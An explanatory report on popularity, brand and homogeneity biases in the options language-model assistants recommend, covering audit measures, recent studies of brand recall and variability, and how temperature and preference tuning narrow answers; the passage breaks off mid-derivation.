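# Popularity, brand and homogeneity biases in the options that language-model assistants propose

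## How an assistant arrives at its proposals, and how narrowness is measured

People increasingly ask language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to buy, where to go, which source to read or which software to use. Someone looking for a drill will find a shelf of them in a shop and pages of links on a search engine, but an assistant usually names only a handful. The customer may never hear of a product the assistant leaves out, so it matters which products it names, whether most of them are already well known, and whether another assistant would name the same ones.

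The person on whose behalf an assistant proposes or chooses is the *principal*, the term economists use for anyone who hands a task to somebody else. How much the principal delegates varies. Someone who types "I need a cordless drill" and picks from the five brands that come back has delegated the search but kept the decision. Telling the assistant to order a drill delegates both, but in either case only a drill on the assistant's list can be chosen.

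Consumer researchers studied short lists of options long before assistants wrote them. Buyers choose from a small *consideration set* rather than from every brand on the market. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to John Howard and Jagdish Sheth's *The Theory of Buyer Behavior* (1969). The set stays small because recalling and comparing alternatives takes effort, and its contents depend partly on the situation that prompts the purchase.

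An assistant supplies options that a buyer would otherwise have to remember. Malthouse and colleagues use the term *generated set* for the short list of options a model produces in answer to a request when nobody has given it a list to choose from. An outsider could in principle check a shop's stockroom or a shopping site's catalogue for what is missing from the display, but a generated set has no such inventory behind it. Its members and their order can also change with each request.

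### How options drop out on the way to an answer

When the principal types only "I need a cordless drill" and the assistant looks nothing up, the names it proposes come from *parametric memory*, which is what a model can recall from training alone. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the request and the words so far, and draws one. After a phrase like "good options include", the fragments of a brand name get a high probability if the brand often appears in such places in the training text. A brand that the text hardly mentions gets almost no probability. University of Exeter's *How are we performing in ChatGPT?* warns that such a brand can do very little about this in the short or medium term. A model may also hold plenty of information about a brand and still not name it in response to such a bare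 request.

The assistant often also searches the web. The model turns the request into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads some of them before it writes. A drill can now be left out because no query matches it, its pages rank too low, or the pages that rank high enough don't mention it. The queries also vary from run to run. For *identifying signal from noise*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive sent 100 prompts to Google's Gemini 3 in each of 13 runs within a week. The model produced about 8.5 queries per prompt, and only eight queries appeared in all 13 runs.

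Links under an answer do not show whether the assistant got the names from its search. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience-research company SparkToro, argued in its recorded webinar *Office Hours* (2026) that assistants mostly choose names first and then look for pages that support them. He conceded that the pages sometimes drive the answer, but gave no measurement of how often.

Once the model has a list of candidates, from search results or a shop's catalogue, it has to choose among them, and two models can choose differently from the same list. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, had three Claude models pick from the same 20 products 1,980 times, and the three never agreed on the top product.

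More options drop out at the last step, when the model writes its short answer. It may name only four of the fifteen drills it has read about. It may also name a brand but no particular drill, or a drill that the principal's local shops do not sell. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, lists both among the faults of chatbots' homeware suggestions. The order matters too, because readers focus on the items near the top of a list.

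Small disadvantages multiply along this path. If a famous drill gets through each of four stages with probability 0.9 and an obscure one with probability 0.6, the famous drill reaches the answer about 66% of the time and the obscure drill about 13%, so a ratio of 1.5 at each stage becomes a ratio of about 5 overall. These numbers are invented, and real stages are neither independent nor always present, since an answer from memory skips the search. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which stage eliminated the obscure drill. For this reason, some researchers switch web search off to isolate memory, while others give the model a fixed list to isolate the choice.

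### Popularity, familiarity and sameness

People use the word "bias" for several patterns in these answers. *Popularity bias* is a tendency to propose options more often the better known they are. To look for it, a researcher ranks many drill brands by how well known they are and checks whether the assistant proposes the better-known ones more often. The researcher might base the ranking on sales, advertising, recognition in surveys or search traffic. These measures can disagree (a brand can advertise heavily and attract few searches), so a finding of popularity bias means little unless the researcher names the measure.

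*Familiarity bias* is the advantage a name the model recognises has over an unknown name when the two options are otherwise described identically. A researcher can test for it by describing two drills with the same voltage, price and customer rating, giving one a famous name and the other an invented one, then swapping the names and counting how often the model chooses the famous one. A model could show no familiarity bias in this test and still show strong popularity bias in the sets it generates, because it never generates obscure brands as options to compare.

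*Homogeneity* is the sameness of proposals across one model's repeated answers or across different models, however well known the proposed options are. An assistant that always named the same five obscure workshops would be perfectly homogeneous across its repeated answers without favouring popular brands. If an assistant instead picked one brand at random in proportion to sales, its answers would vary even though the method favours popular brands.

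Sameness within one model and sameness across models also need to be measured separately. In a comparison of consumer-product recommendations, Amplifying found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode agreed with each other more than ChatGPT agreed with itself from run to run. This can happen when one assistant's answers vary less than the other's. Suppose one assistant names brand A in 60% of its answers and brand B in 40%. Two of its answers agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), but they each agree 60% of the time with an assistant that always names A.

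### Biased compared with what?

Favouring popular drills is not by itself an error. People who use tools for a living tend to stop buying bad ones, a large maker usually has more spare batteries and service centres, and two thousand reviews give a more reliable estimate of a drill's quality than twelve do. To the extent that this holds, popularity is evidence of quality, and an assistant that ignored it would give worse advice. But popularity also reflects advertising budgets, deals for shelf space and decades-long head starts, none of which helps the principal judge the drill. How far popularity reflects quality presumably varies by product category.

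A claim of bias needs a stated benchmark. Under *equal exposure*, every brand should come up equally often, whether its drills are good or bad. This suits someone worried about sellers' access to customers, but it is a poor standard for a buyer. Under *market share*, proposals should match what people already buy, so the benchmark includes any distortions in the market. *Fit with the user's needs* is closest to what the principal wants but hardest to apply, because somebody has to establish what the needs were and which drills meet them. CHOICE could approximate this benchmark for product quality because it runs its own accredited test laboratory, and it found poor performers and potentially dangerous items among the chatbots' picks.

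The same answers can be unbiased by one benchmark and biased by another. Suppose four drill makers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the market, and an assistant that names one drill at a time names the makers in those proportions. It has no bias relative to market share, but relative to equal exposure it favours the leader by 15 percentage points (40 against 25). Whether its answers fit depends on who was asking. If half of the principals wanted something light and cheap, and the smallest maker has the best drill of that kind, the assistant should have named that maker in about half of its answers but did so in only a tenth.

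Suppose many people use the same assistant, and the leader's drill is the best guess for a principal about whom the assistant knows nothing. If the assistant always gives its best guess, each answer is reasonable on its own, but the leader receives 100% of proposals even though its market share is 40%. The theory of algorithmic monoculture covers such aggregate effects among many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm or on highly correlated ones.

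Every benchmark also requires a list of the options the model could have proposed. Malthouse and colleagues argue that researchers must define this competitive set independently of the model's answers, because a list compiled from those answers leaves out the brands that never appear. In their audit, they started with market data and then added brands that appeared in trial runs. The set therefore depends partly on the models' answers, but the trial runs only added brands, so the audit can still show which brands from the market data the models omit.

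### The measures

Let a researcher send the drill request $n$ times, in fresh sessions, and write $r_{bj}$ for the rank of brand $b$ in answer $j$. The *brand recommendation probability*, BRP@k, is the probability that a brand appears among the first $k$ recommendations. Malthouse and colleagues, who introduced it in their audit of six models, estimate it as a plain proportion:

$$\text{BRP@}k = \frac{\text{number of answers with } r_{bj} \le k}{n}$$

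Rank enters with the *mean reciprocal rank*, an older measure from information retrieval. A brand scores 1 for an answer that puts it first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and 0 for absence, and the researcher averages the scores:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_{bj}}$$

with absent brands contributing zero. MRR@k counts only the first $k$ places. The two measures do different work. In the audit, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi all had a BRP@5 of 1 for cordless drills, so BRP@5 could not separate them, while MRR put DeWalt on top. If the order had been random, all five would have scored about 0.46, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. MRR has its own ambiguity, though. A brand that comes second in every answer scores 0.5, and so does a brand that comes first in half of the answers and is absent from the rest. Reporting both measures removes the confusion.

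The *share of options never proposed* is the number of brands in the competitive set that appeared in no answer, divided by the size of the set. This share shrinks as the researcher collects more answers. A brand with a true probability of 1% per answer has a 67% chance of appearing in none of 40 answers, so "never" means "not in $n$ answers", and $n$ should be reported with the share.

For sameness, the usual measure is the *Jaccard index* of two lists $A$ and $B$, the number of names they share divided by the number of different names in the two together:

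$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of five with three names in common contain seven different names between them, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. Its average over pairs of answers from one model measures homogeneity within that model, and its average over pairs with one answer from each of two models measures homogeneity across them. Lists overlap more by chance when the market is small. Two random lists of five share 2.5 names on average when drawn from ten sellers, and 0.125 when drawn from two hundred. Lists of unequal length score low even when one contains the other, so a list of three inside a list of ten gets 0.3.

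Concentration has a standard measure in the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of squared shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared brand shares, so shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Four equal shares would give 0.25, and a single brand with all the mentions would give 1. Competition authorities often enter the shares as percentages, which turns 0.30 into 3,000. The index equals the chance that two mentions, drawn independently at random, name the same brand. Its inverse, here 3.3, is the number of equally large brands that would produce the same concentration.

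HHI can mislead when applied to generated sets. If an assistant names the same five drills in every answer, each drill gets 20% of the mentions and the HHI is 0.20. This is lower than the HHI of the four-maker market above, even though the assistant's answers never change and their average Jaccard index is 1. HHI also cannot reveal popularity bias by itself, because the sum of squares stays the same if the largest and smallest brands swap shares.

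### What a single answer is worth

All of these measures are calculated over many answers, so a single answer is a poor guide to them. A brand with a BRP@5 of 60% is missing from two answers in five, so an owner who asks only once may wrongly conclude that the assistant never proposes it. In January 2026, SparkToro published a report on how much answers vary in practice, *NEW Research: AIs are highly inconsistent when recommending brands or products*. Fishkin carried out the study with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells tools for tracking how often assistants mention a brand.

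About 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. For Google they used the AI Overview above the search results, or AI Mode where no overview appeared. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that each prompt ran 60 to 100 times per platform, for 2,961 runs in all. The subjects ranged from chef's knives and headphones to cancer hospitals and science-fiction novels. According to SparkToro's webinar, everyone in the main study pasted identical text, and free wording was used in separate tests, although Communicate's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that the volunteers phrased the questions in their own words.

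Two answers to the same prompt contained the same set of brands less than 1% of the time on ChatGPT and Google, and slightly more than 1% of the time on Claude, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO (2026). The order also matched in fewer than one pair in a thousand. In the webinar, Fishkin said a person would have to ask Google 124 times to get the same list twice. If 1 in 124 is the chance that two given answers match, as ECO's description implies, a repeat should come sooner, because 16 answers contain 120 pairs and should include about one match on average.

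An exact match is also a very strict test. An assistant that always names the same three brands of drill and picks two more at random from fifteen others can produce 105 different lists. Two of its answers would match less than 1% of the time, even though three brands appear in every answer. The volunteers seem to have seen a weaker form of this pattern. Communicate reports that the three most frequent brands for a prompt appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. ChatGPT named City of Hope, a cancer hospital, in 69 of 71 answers, but put it first in only about a third of them.

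The number of different options named depended a lot on the size of the market. Google named 211 different science-fiction novels in 99 answers. SparkToro counted eleven places to buy a Volvo in Greater Los Angeles, and the platforms together named nine of them, so two of the eleven (18%) were never proposed. Calculating the same share for novels would require first deciding which novels were eligible.

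Real users word their requests differently, so Fishkin and O'Donnell also asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a relative who travels. The requests had an average semantic similarity of 0.081, where 1 means identical meaning. SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* treats this as normal human behaviour. Gumshoe put the requests through seven families of models, and Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77% of the 994 answers. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* notes that the brands changed when the stated purpose changed, for instance to gaming or podcasting. A similar test that asked for design agencies for a coffee shop gave much lower percentages, probably because there are so many agencies.

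For independent answers, the 95% margin of error on a proportion $p$ is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which at $p = 0.5$ is 10 percentage points for 100 answers and 13 for 60. Gumshoe later published guidance with a design of ten prompts, seven phrasings of each and seven models, or 490 answers per pass. One pass gives a margin of about 5 points and twenty passes give 1 point, close to the formula's 4.4 and 1.0. These margins apply only to those ten prompts on those seven models, and more passes will not show whether the prompts represent what customers ask.

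The study has not been peer reviewed, and one of its two partners sells the kind of tracking whose usefulness it examined. Fishkin disclosed this, and he had initially expected to find such tracking pointless. A more serious limit here is that volunteers, by design, used their own accounts and settings. The variation therefore reflects both a model's randomness and differences between people's set-ups, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

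The cordless-drill lists varied much less than Fishkin's. Malthouse and colleagues sent their prompt directly to the models through the developers' programming interfaces, with web search off and no user history, and asked for up to five brands. Five brands had a BRP@5 of 1, so all 240 lists (40 from each of six models) held the same five names. DeWalt also ranked consistently highest, whereas Fishkin concluded that rank is noise and that marketers should ignore it. His volunteers asked for no set number of names and got anywhere from two to more than ten, which alone makes exact repeats rare. Drills may also be a more settled category than most of those Fishkin tested. Search Engine Journal reports that he and O'Donnell left open whether requests through a programming interface vary as much as those typed into the apps. Running identical prompts both ways would show how much of the gap comes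 from the set-up.

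## Which names a model recalls without being given a list

Malthouse and colleagues asked six models about cordless drills, and all six named the same five brands every time, though many other companies make drills. The models could not look anything up, so whatever sets those five brands apart must come from training, where how often a name appears in the text and which words appear around it both matter.

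### Frequency and context in the training text

Training text mentions a few names very often and most names rarely. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. The United States and France appear very often, and the vast majority of countries far less. Larger countries also tend to be mentioned more (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can often tell which of two countries is larger by picking the more frequent name. Treating a frequently mentioned brand as probably good would be a similar shortcut, though this study did not look at brands.

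Models also recall a fact more easily when it is mentioned more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tested six versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in training and found that the chance of correct recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The evidence on products is thinner. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) compared books, clothing, electronics and kitchenware, and found that models generally did better in categories whose item names are more common in a large public collection of training text. Four categories are too few to separate the effect of frequency from other differences between them.

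But frequency alone can't explain the drill lists. The web contains far more text about Apple than about DeWalt, yet models don't propose Apple when asked for a drill. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) found that models tend to learn which words occur together rather than the facts that the words express. The answer to a request that mentions only drills should therefore depend on how often a brand's name appears alongside discussion of drills, especially advice about which one to buy.

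A simplified model makes this concrete. Let $N_b$ be the number of times brand $b$ appears in the training text, and $q_b$ the fraction of those appearances that come in advice about drills. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would continue a sentence of drill advice with brand $b$ with probability

$$P(b \mid \text{drill advice}) = \frac{N_b\,q_b}{\sum_i N_i\,q_i}$$

where the sum runs over all brands. Take a conglomerate with a million mentions, 1% of them in drill advice, and a specialist toolmaker with 100,000 mentions, 30% of them in drill advice. The products are 10,000 and 30,000, so the model would name the specialist three times as often, even though the conglomerate's name is ten times as common. (These numbers are invented.)

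This is also why a prompt that gives only a category favours the names with the strongest overall link to that category. If the only cue is "drill", a brand that writers mostly mention when discussing cheap tools for new homeowners is at a disadvantage, because its strongest links are to words that the prompt doesn't contain.

Small changes in wording can change which brand a model names. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave unfinished sentences to the raw version of the model Tulu, before any training as an assistant. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20. So the raw model already associated Chrome with being well known and Firefox with being recommended. In 16 categories, finished assistants recommend a different brand from the one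 they name when asked for any brand, but phrasing the unfinished sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in only 7 to 10 of these, depending on the raw model.

### Early evidence on films and global brands

The first studies of this kind found a tilt towards famous names. He, Steck and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, gave GPT-4 and three other models real and staged conversations in which someone wanted a film, and asked for 20 titles. They compared these with the titles people had suggested in the same conversations. In one collection, written by paid participants, the films people suggested most often each made up about 2% of human suggestions, while the films GPT-4 suggested most often, such as *The Shawshank Redemption*, appeared about 5% of the time. In a collection from Reddit, the figures were under 0.3% for people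 and about 1.5% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 favoured similar films in both collections, although the people in them had favoured different ones. He and colleagues suggested that its favourites reflect popularity in the training text. This fits the account above, but they could not check it. They also found that the GPT models relied mostly on what the person said they wanted. Removing the film titles from the conversation lowered these models' accuracy by less than 10% on average, while keeping only the titles lowered the tested models' accuracy by more than 60%.

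*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) tested GPT-4o and three small open models on shoe, clothing, drink and electronics brands. The models filled a blank in a sentence with a positive, neutral or negative word, or chose which brand a given word described. All four linked global brands such as Nike with positive words and local brands with negative ones, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.49. When the researchers replaced the brand names with the words "global brand" and "local brand", the link was stronger in seven of eight comparisons. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the idea of a global brand, not from the models knowing local names less well.

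It also didn't carry over consistently to recommendations. When the prompt gave the buyer's country and offered a global and a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o chose the local brand 75% of the time, Llama 3 85% and Mistral 76%, while Gemma chose it only 23% of the time. For electronics, however, GPT-4o chose the global brand 98% of the time. Because "a local brand" was one of the answers offered, no model had to name a local shoemaker in Nepal or Nigeria, which is presumably the hard part of answering from memory.

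Later work asked models for brand names without giving them a list, repeated each request many times and compared the answers with outside data on the brands. The results were more complicated than models simply favoring the biggest brands.

### Five product categories, 1,200 lists

Malthouse and colleagues ran the most careful test of recall so far. They tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Besides cordless drills, they asked for hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises, using the same procedure and collecting 240 lists per category, or 1,200 in all.

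Many large brands never came up. No model named Craftsman or Black+Decker for drills; L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op for hiking jackets; Braun or Philips for coffee makers; Freshpet for cat food; or Virgin Voyages or Regent Seven Seas for cruises. When a brand appears in none of 240 lists, the true chance that a list includes it is very probably below about 1.2%, at least for these models and this wording.

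Craftsman's complete absence is more extreme than the training text alone would suggest. If the models drew names in proportion to their share of drill advice, a brand with a 2% share would appear in about a tenth of five-name lists, or about 23 of the 240. Either Craftsman's share is far smaller than that, which seems unlikely for such a familiar brand, or the models name the leading brands more often than their share would predict. The tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant probably causes some of this effect.

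A brand's popularity with consumers did not explain whether it appeared in the lists. Malthouse and colleagues measured popularity with salience scores from BrandZ, a set of consumer surveys by the market-research company Kantar. A brand is salient if it readily comes to buyers' minds. The evidence for popularity bias was strongest for cruises, where Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162) had the highest salience and were also among the most prominent in the lists. But Viking did well with a salience of 70, and Disney Cruise Line, at 111, hardly ever appeared. (Disney's mean reciprocal rank was reported as 0.015, but it should be zero if five other cruise lines filled all five places in every list, as also reported, so one of these figures must be slightly off.) In the other four categories, salience had little relation to prominence.

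Price seemed to matter more for drills and hiking jackets, where the models favoured expensive or professional brands such as DeWalt, Milwaukee, Patagonia and Arc'teryx over mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer. One possible reason is that people who write buying advice online are often enthusiasts who care about high-end products. That would raise $q_b$ for Arc'teryx without making it widely known. The pattern did not hold for coffee makers, cat food or cruises, and the researchers don't know what distinguishes the categories.

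How much people search for a brand did predict its prominence. The researchers collected five measures of visibility for 82 brands: advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google search interest and views of the brand's Wikipedia page. All five correlated positively with prominence. Search interest had a correlation of 0.63 with the square root of the mean reciprocal rank. Taking the square root limits the influence of a few very high scores.

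The five measures overlap a lot because people tend to search for the brands they also read and talk about. To separate their effects, the researchers used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimates towards zero to keep them stable when predictors overlap. Search interest had the largest effect, followed by online conversation, and the other three effects were close to zero. A related method that drops weak predictors kept only search interest and online conversation. In a regression without shrinkage, search interest was again strongest, and press mentions also had a detectable effect. These results don't show that searches cause recommendations, since a good product, for instance, could raise both.

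Malthouse and colleagues counted searches for the brand together with its category, such as "Patagonia hiking jacket", to avoid confusion with other meanings of the name. These counts measure almost directly how strongly people connect the brand with the product, and so approximate $N_b q_b$ rather than $N_b$, which helps to explain the search measure's success. Wikipedia views count interest in the whole company for any reason, and they added nothing once the other measures were in the model.

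### Brands that models know but leave out

A brand could be missing from the lists because the model has no information about it, or because the prompt doesn't elicit it. Malthouse and colleagues tried to determine which explanation applied to Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, which had both scored zero.

The first prompts described a buyer without naming or describing either brand. One described someone who watches building tutorials online and needs a drill for home projects but isn't a contractor. Another described a teacher who wants a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school field trips. Each product had 20 such prompts, and each of the six models answered every prompt twice. Craftsman now appeared in 35.4% of the 240 drill lists, and L.L.Bean in 5.4% of the 240 jacket lists.

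This is a big change for Craftsman, though its mean reciprocal rank of 0.108 implies that it typically came around third when it appeared. L.L.Bean appeared in 13 of 240 lists, even though it sells practical outdoor clothing for ordinary people. Both brands started from zero, so a new prompt could not have made them appear less often. A random selection of brands would also have included some that appeared less often, since each list has only five places.

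The paper's results section describes these prompts as drawn from a general library of 100, with 20 per category, but its limitations section describes them as a small set handwritten for these two brands. If the limitations section is right, the 35.4% figure probably overstates how often Craftsman would appear in answers to ordinary requests from home hobbyists.

The researchers then wrote prompts using language from the brands' own marketing, which no real customer would write. In response, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. So the models had already connected both names with their marketing, even though a plain request for a drill or a jacket did not bring them up. The probes are weaker evidence of whether the models know what the brands are good for. A model could produce a name from a slogan just because the two often occur together, which is the sort of shallow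 learning that Zhang described.

Work on ordinary facts shows the same gap between storing something and being able to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer comes, either alone or followed by a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club).

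GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. The best models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, frequently by more than 25 percentage points. Models also had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the original text, but when given a list of choices, they recognised the right answer as easily as they did for questions in the original order.

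A request for a drill brand probably resembles one of these reversed questions. Text about Craftsman usually introduces the company and then its tools, whereas a customer starts with the tool and asks for a company. If so, a less prominent brand has two disadvantages when the prompt lists no brands, even if the model knows about it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning might also help models recall neglected brands, but a drill request has many acceptable answers, so a model that recalls DeWalt immediately can answer without searching further.

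### From category leaders to start-ups

Most brands on Malthouse's list are large. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) includes much smaller companies. It covers about 37,000 runs of 215 prompts in 19 sectors, many of them business software. The assistants could search the web, so the results reflect search as well as memory. The main models were GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort.

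The team sorted 533 brands into five tiers by prominence. Leaders and their main challengers came from rankings by Gartner and G2, which rate business software. Mid-sized companies came from the business database Crunchbase, specialists largely from recent start-up classes, and regional firms from national company registers and similar sources. The tiers reflect how widely known a brand is in its sector, not its sales.

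The table gives the share of relevant runs in which a brand surfaced with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, and the share of brands that never surfaced in any run, with any model or search tool. A brand counts as surfaced even if it appeared in the search queries or the pages found but not in the answer.

| Tier | Surfaced in a relevant run | Never surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 0% |
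| Established challengers | 60% | 0% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 12% |
| Specialists | 8% | 48% |
| Regional players | 3% | 52% |

Most of the 37,000 runs concerned other sectors, so a brand's absence from all of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 19 sectors, a typical brand could sensibly appear in around 11 prompts and 2,000 runs. The team also counted a brand only if two models detected it, which they acknowledge misses some mentions. On the other hand, they drafted part of the brand list with a language model, which is unlikely to list companies it cannot recall, so the study may leave out the least-known ones. The percentages were nearly the same for the about 320 brands that the team selected by hand.

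Once a brand had surfaced, its tier had much less effect on whether assistants recommended it. Assistants recommended leaders that surfaced in 25 to 41% of cases, challengers in 37 to 52%, specialists in 25 to 36% and regional players in 13 to 26%. The specialists that surfaced were presumably unusually good matches for the request, so these rates don't show that assistants would recommend an average specialist as often as Salesforce if both surfaced.

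Newer models named more brands but still rarely included lesser-known ones. On a set of 50 prompts, GPT-5.5 mentioned 16.4 different brands per answer and GPT-5.4 Mini 7.7, but brands in the two lowest tiers were still absent about 96 to 99% of the time. Longer conversations did not help either. In 750 four-turn dialogues with GPT-5.4 Mini, a simulated buyer mostly asked for more detail about brands from the first answer. A real buyer who asked for lesser-known alternatives might be given more of them.

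Jack, Lehman and their two co-authors work for Unusual, a company that sells marketing services for this problem. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, lists Will Jack and Keller Maloney as its founders and describes its business as changing AI models' answers about a brand to bring in more customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) also describes it as working on brands' visibility in AI models. The paper gives marketing advice for each tier, but the study did not test whether marketing can make an invisible brand visible. None of this makes the counts wrong, but the company benefits if small brands believe that they are invisible and that the right marketing can fix it.

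The tiers are also circular, because the rankings that put a company in the top tier are themselves web pages that assistants find and read. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), another audit with hand-assigned tiers, acknowledges that its tiers are a proxy for prominence on the web. Its results, like those based on Unusual's tiers, therefore measure the size of an expected effect and do not independently prove that prominence matters.

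### Why audits disagree about popularity

Malthouse and colleagues reported very limited evidence of popularity bias. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested search assistants in Italy and found a persistent popularity bias that was equally strong with web search on or off. The findings differ mostly because the two teams measured different things.

Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand's name. Malthouse and colleagues used the word "popularity" only for salience in surveys, but found that search interest best predicted prominence. If both teams had measured popularity by search interest, both would have reported popularity bias. Their search measures differ, since Monaco and colleagues left out the category, but the two measures are much closer to each other than either is to a survey.

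The surveys also have a narrow range. BrandZ mostly covers leading brands, so its scores mainly compare famous brands with each other. Salience may make little difference among those brands but still affect whether a model recalls a brand at all. Jack and colleagues' tiers run from Salesforce down to recent start-ups, and over that range prominence makes a very large difference.

The teams also chose their brands differently. The Italian study counts a brand only if some assistant mentioned it at least five times. For drills, this rule would remove Craftsman and Black+Decker, two famous brands that scored zero, and make the data look more like popularity bias. In the tier audit, the bias would look weaker because the rule would remove mostly start-ups and regional firms, obscure brands that scored zero. A list fixed in advance can also omit brands that assistants name. In *Who Owns the AI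 Recommendation?* (2026), when none of the listed brands appeared in the answers to a question, the assistants had usually named a specialist missing from the list.

It also matters whether an audit counts every brand on a list or only the top choice. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, separately, to make recommendations and say which brand they would pick. The brand models named most often was typically the market leader, such as Nike for running shoes. In 26 categories, the most common pick was a different brand, usually a smaller or more specialised one, such as Brooks. The brand a model had named first was on its list of recommendations 83% of the time but was its final pick only 31% of the time. Market leaders would therefore look stronger in an audit of these answers that counted mentions than in one that counted final picks.

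## Why answers repeat, and how alike different models are

In Malthouse and colleagues' audit, six models put the same five drill brands in every list. This can happen only if each model repeats the same brands across its own lists and those brands are also the same from model to model. Researchers understand the repetition within one model better than the similarity between models.

### Temperature

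A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's draws are. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model names four drill makers 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the software squares the shares to get 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.30, which gives new shares of about 53, 30, 13 and 3%. The HHI rises from 0.30 to 0.39, so two answers now name the same maker 39% of the time. At temperatures near zero, the model names the most common maker almost every time, while at $T = 2$ the shares flatten to about 33, 28, 23 and 16%.

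Small brands lose most from this sharpening. The leader was 4 times as likely as the smallest maker at $T = 1$ and is 16 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. (The software applies temperature to each word fragment, so the calculation is exact only if the first fragment settles which brand the model names.)

Many set-ups also exclude unlikely fragments. With a common setting, top-p of 0.9, the software keeps fragments in order of likelihood until their probabilities add up to 90%, then discards the rest. In the example, the first three makers together reach 90%, so the model would never name the fourth.

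Raising the temperature makes a model name small brands more often, but it also makes every other unlikely word more likely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that higher temperatures are only weakly linked to novelty in writing and more strongly linked to incoherence.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

A model can be sharpened even at a temperature of 1 because of how developers turn a raw model into an assistant. They usually start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference tuning*, people then rate or compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They call this tendency *typicality bias* and argue that tuning on such ratings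 narrows a model's answers.

Their argument is short enough to give in full. For a given request, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the raw model gives answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the true quality of that answer. An answer that the raw model finds likely is typical of its training text, so they write the reward $R(y)$ that raters give as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, leaving out noise:

$$R(y) = Q(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

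Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the raw model. If $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty, the best solution is the raw probability multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Putting the reward into this formula gives

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{Q(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

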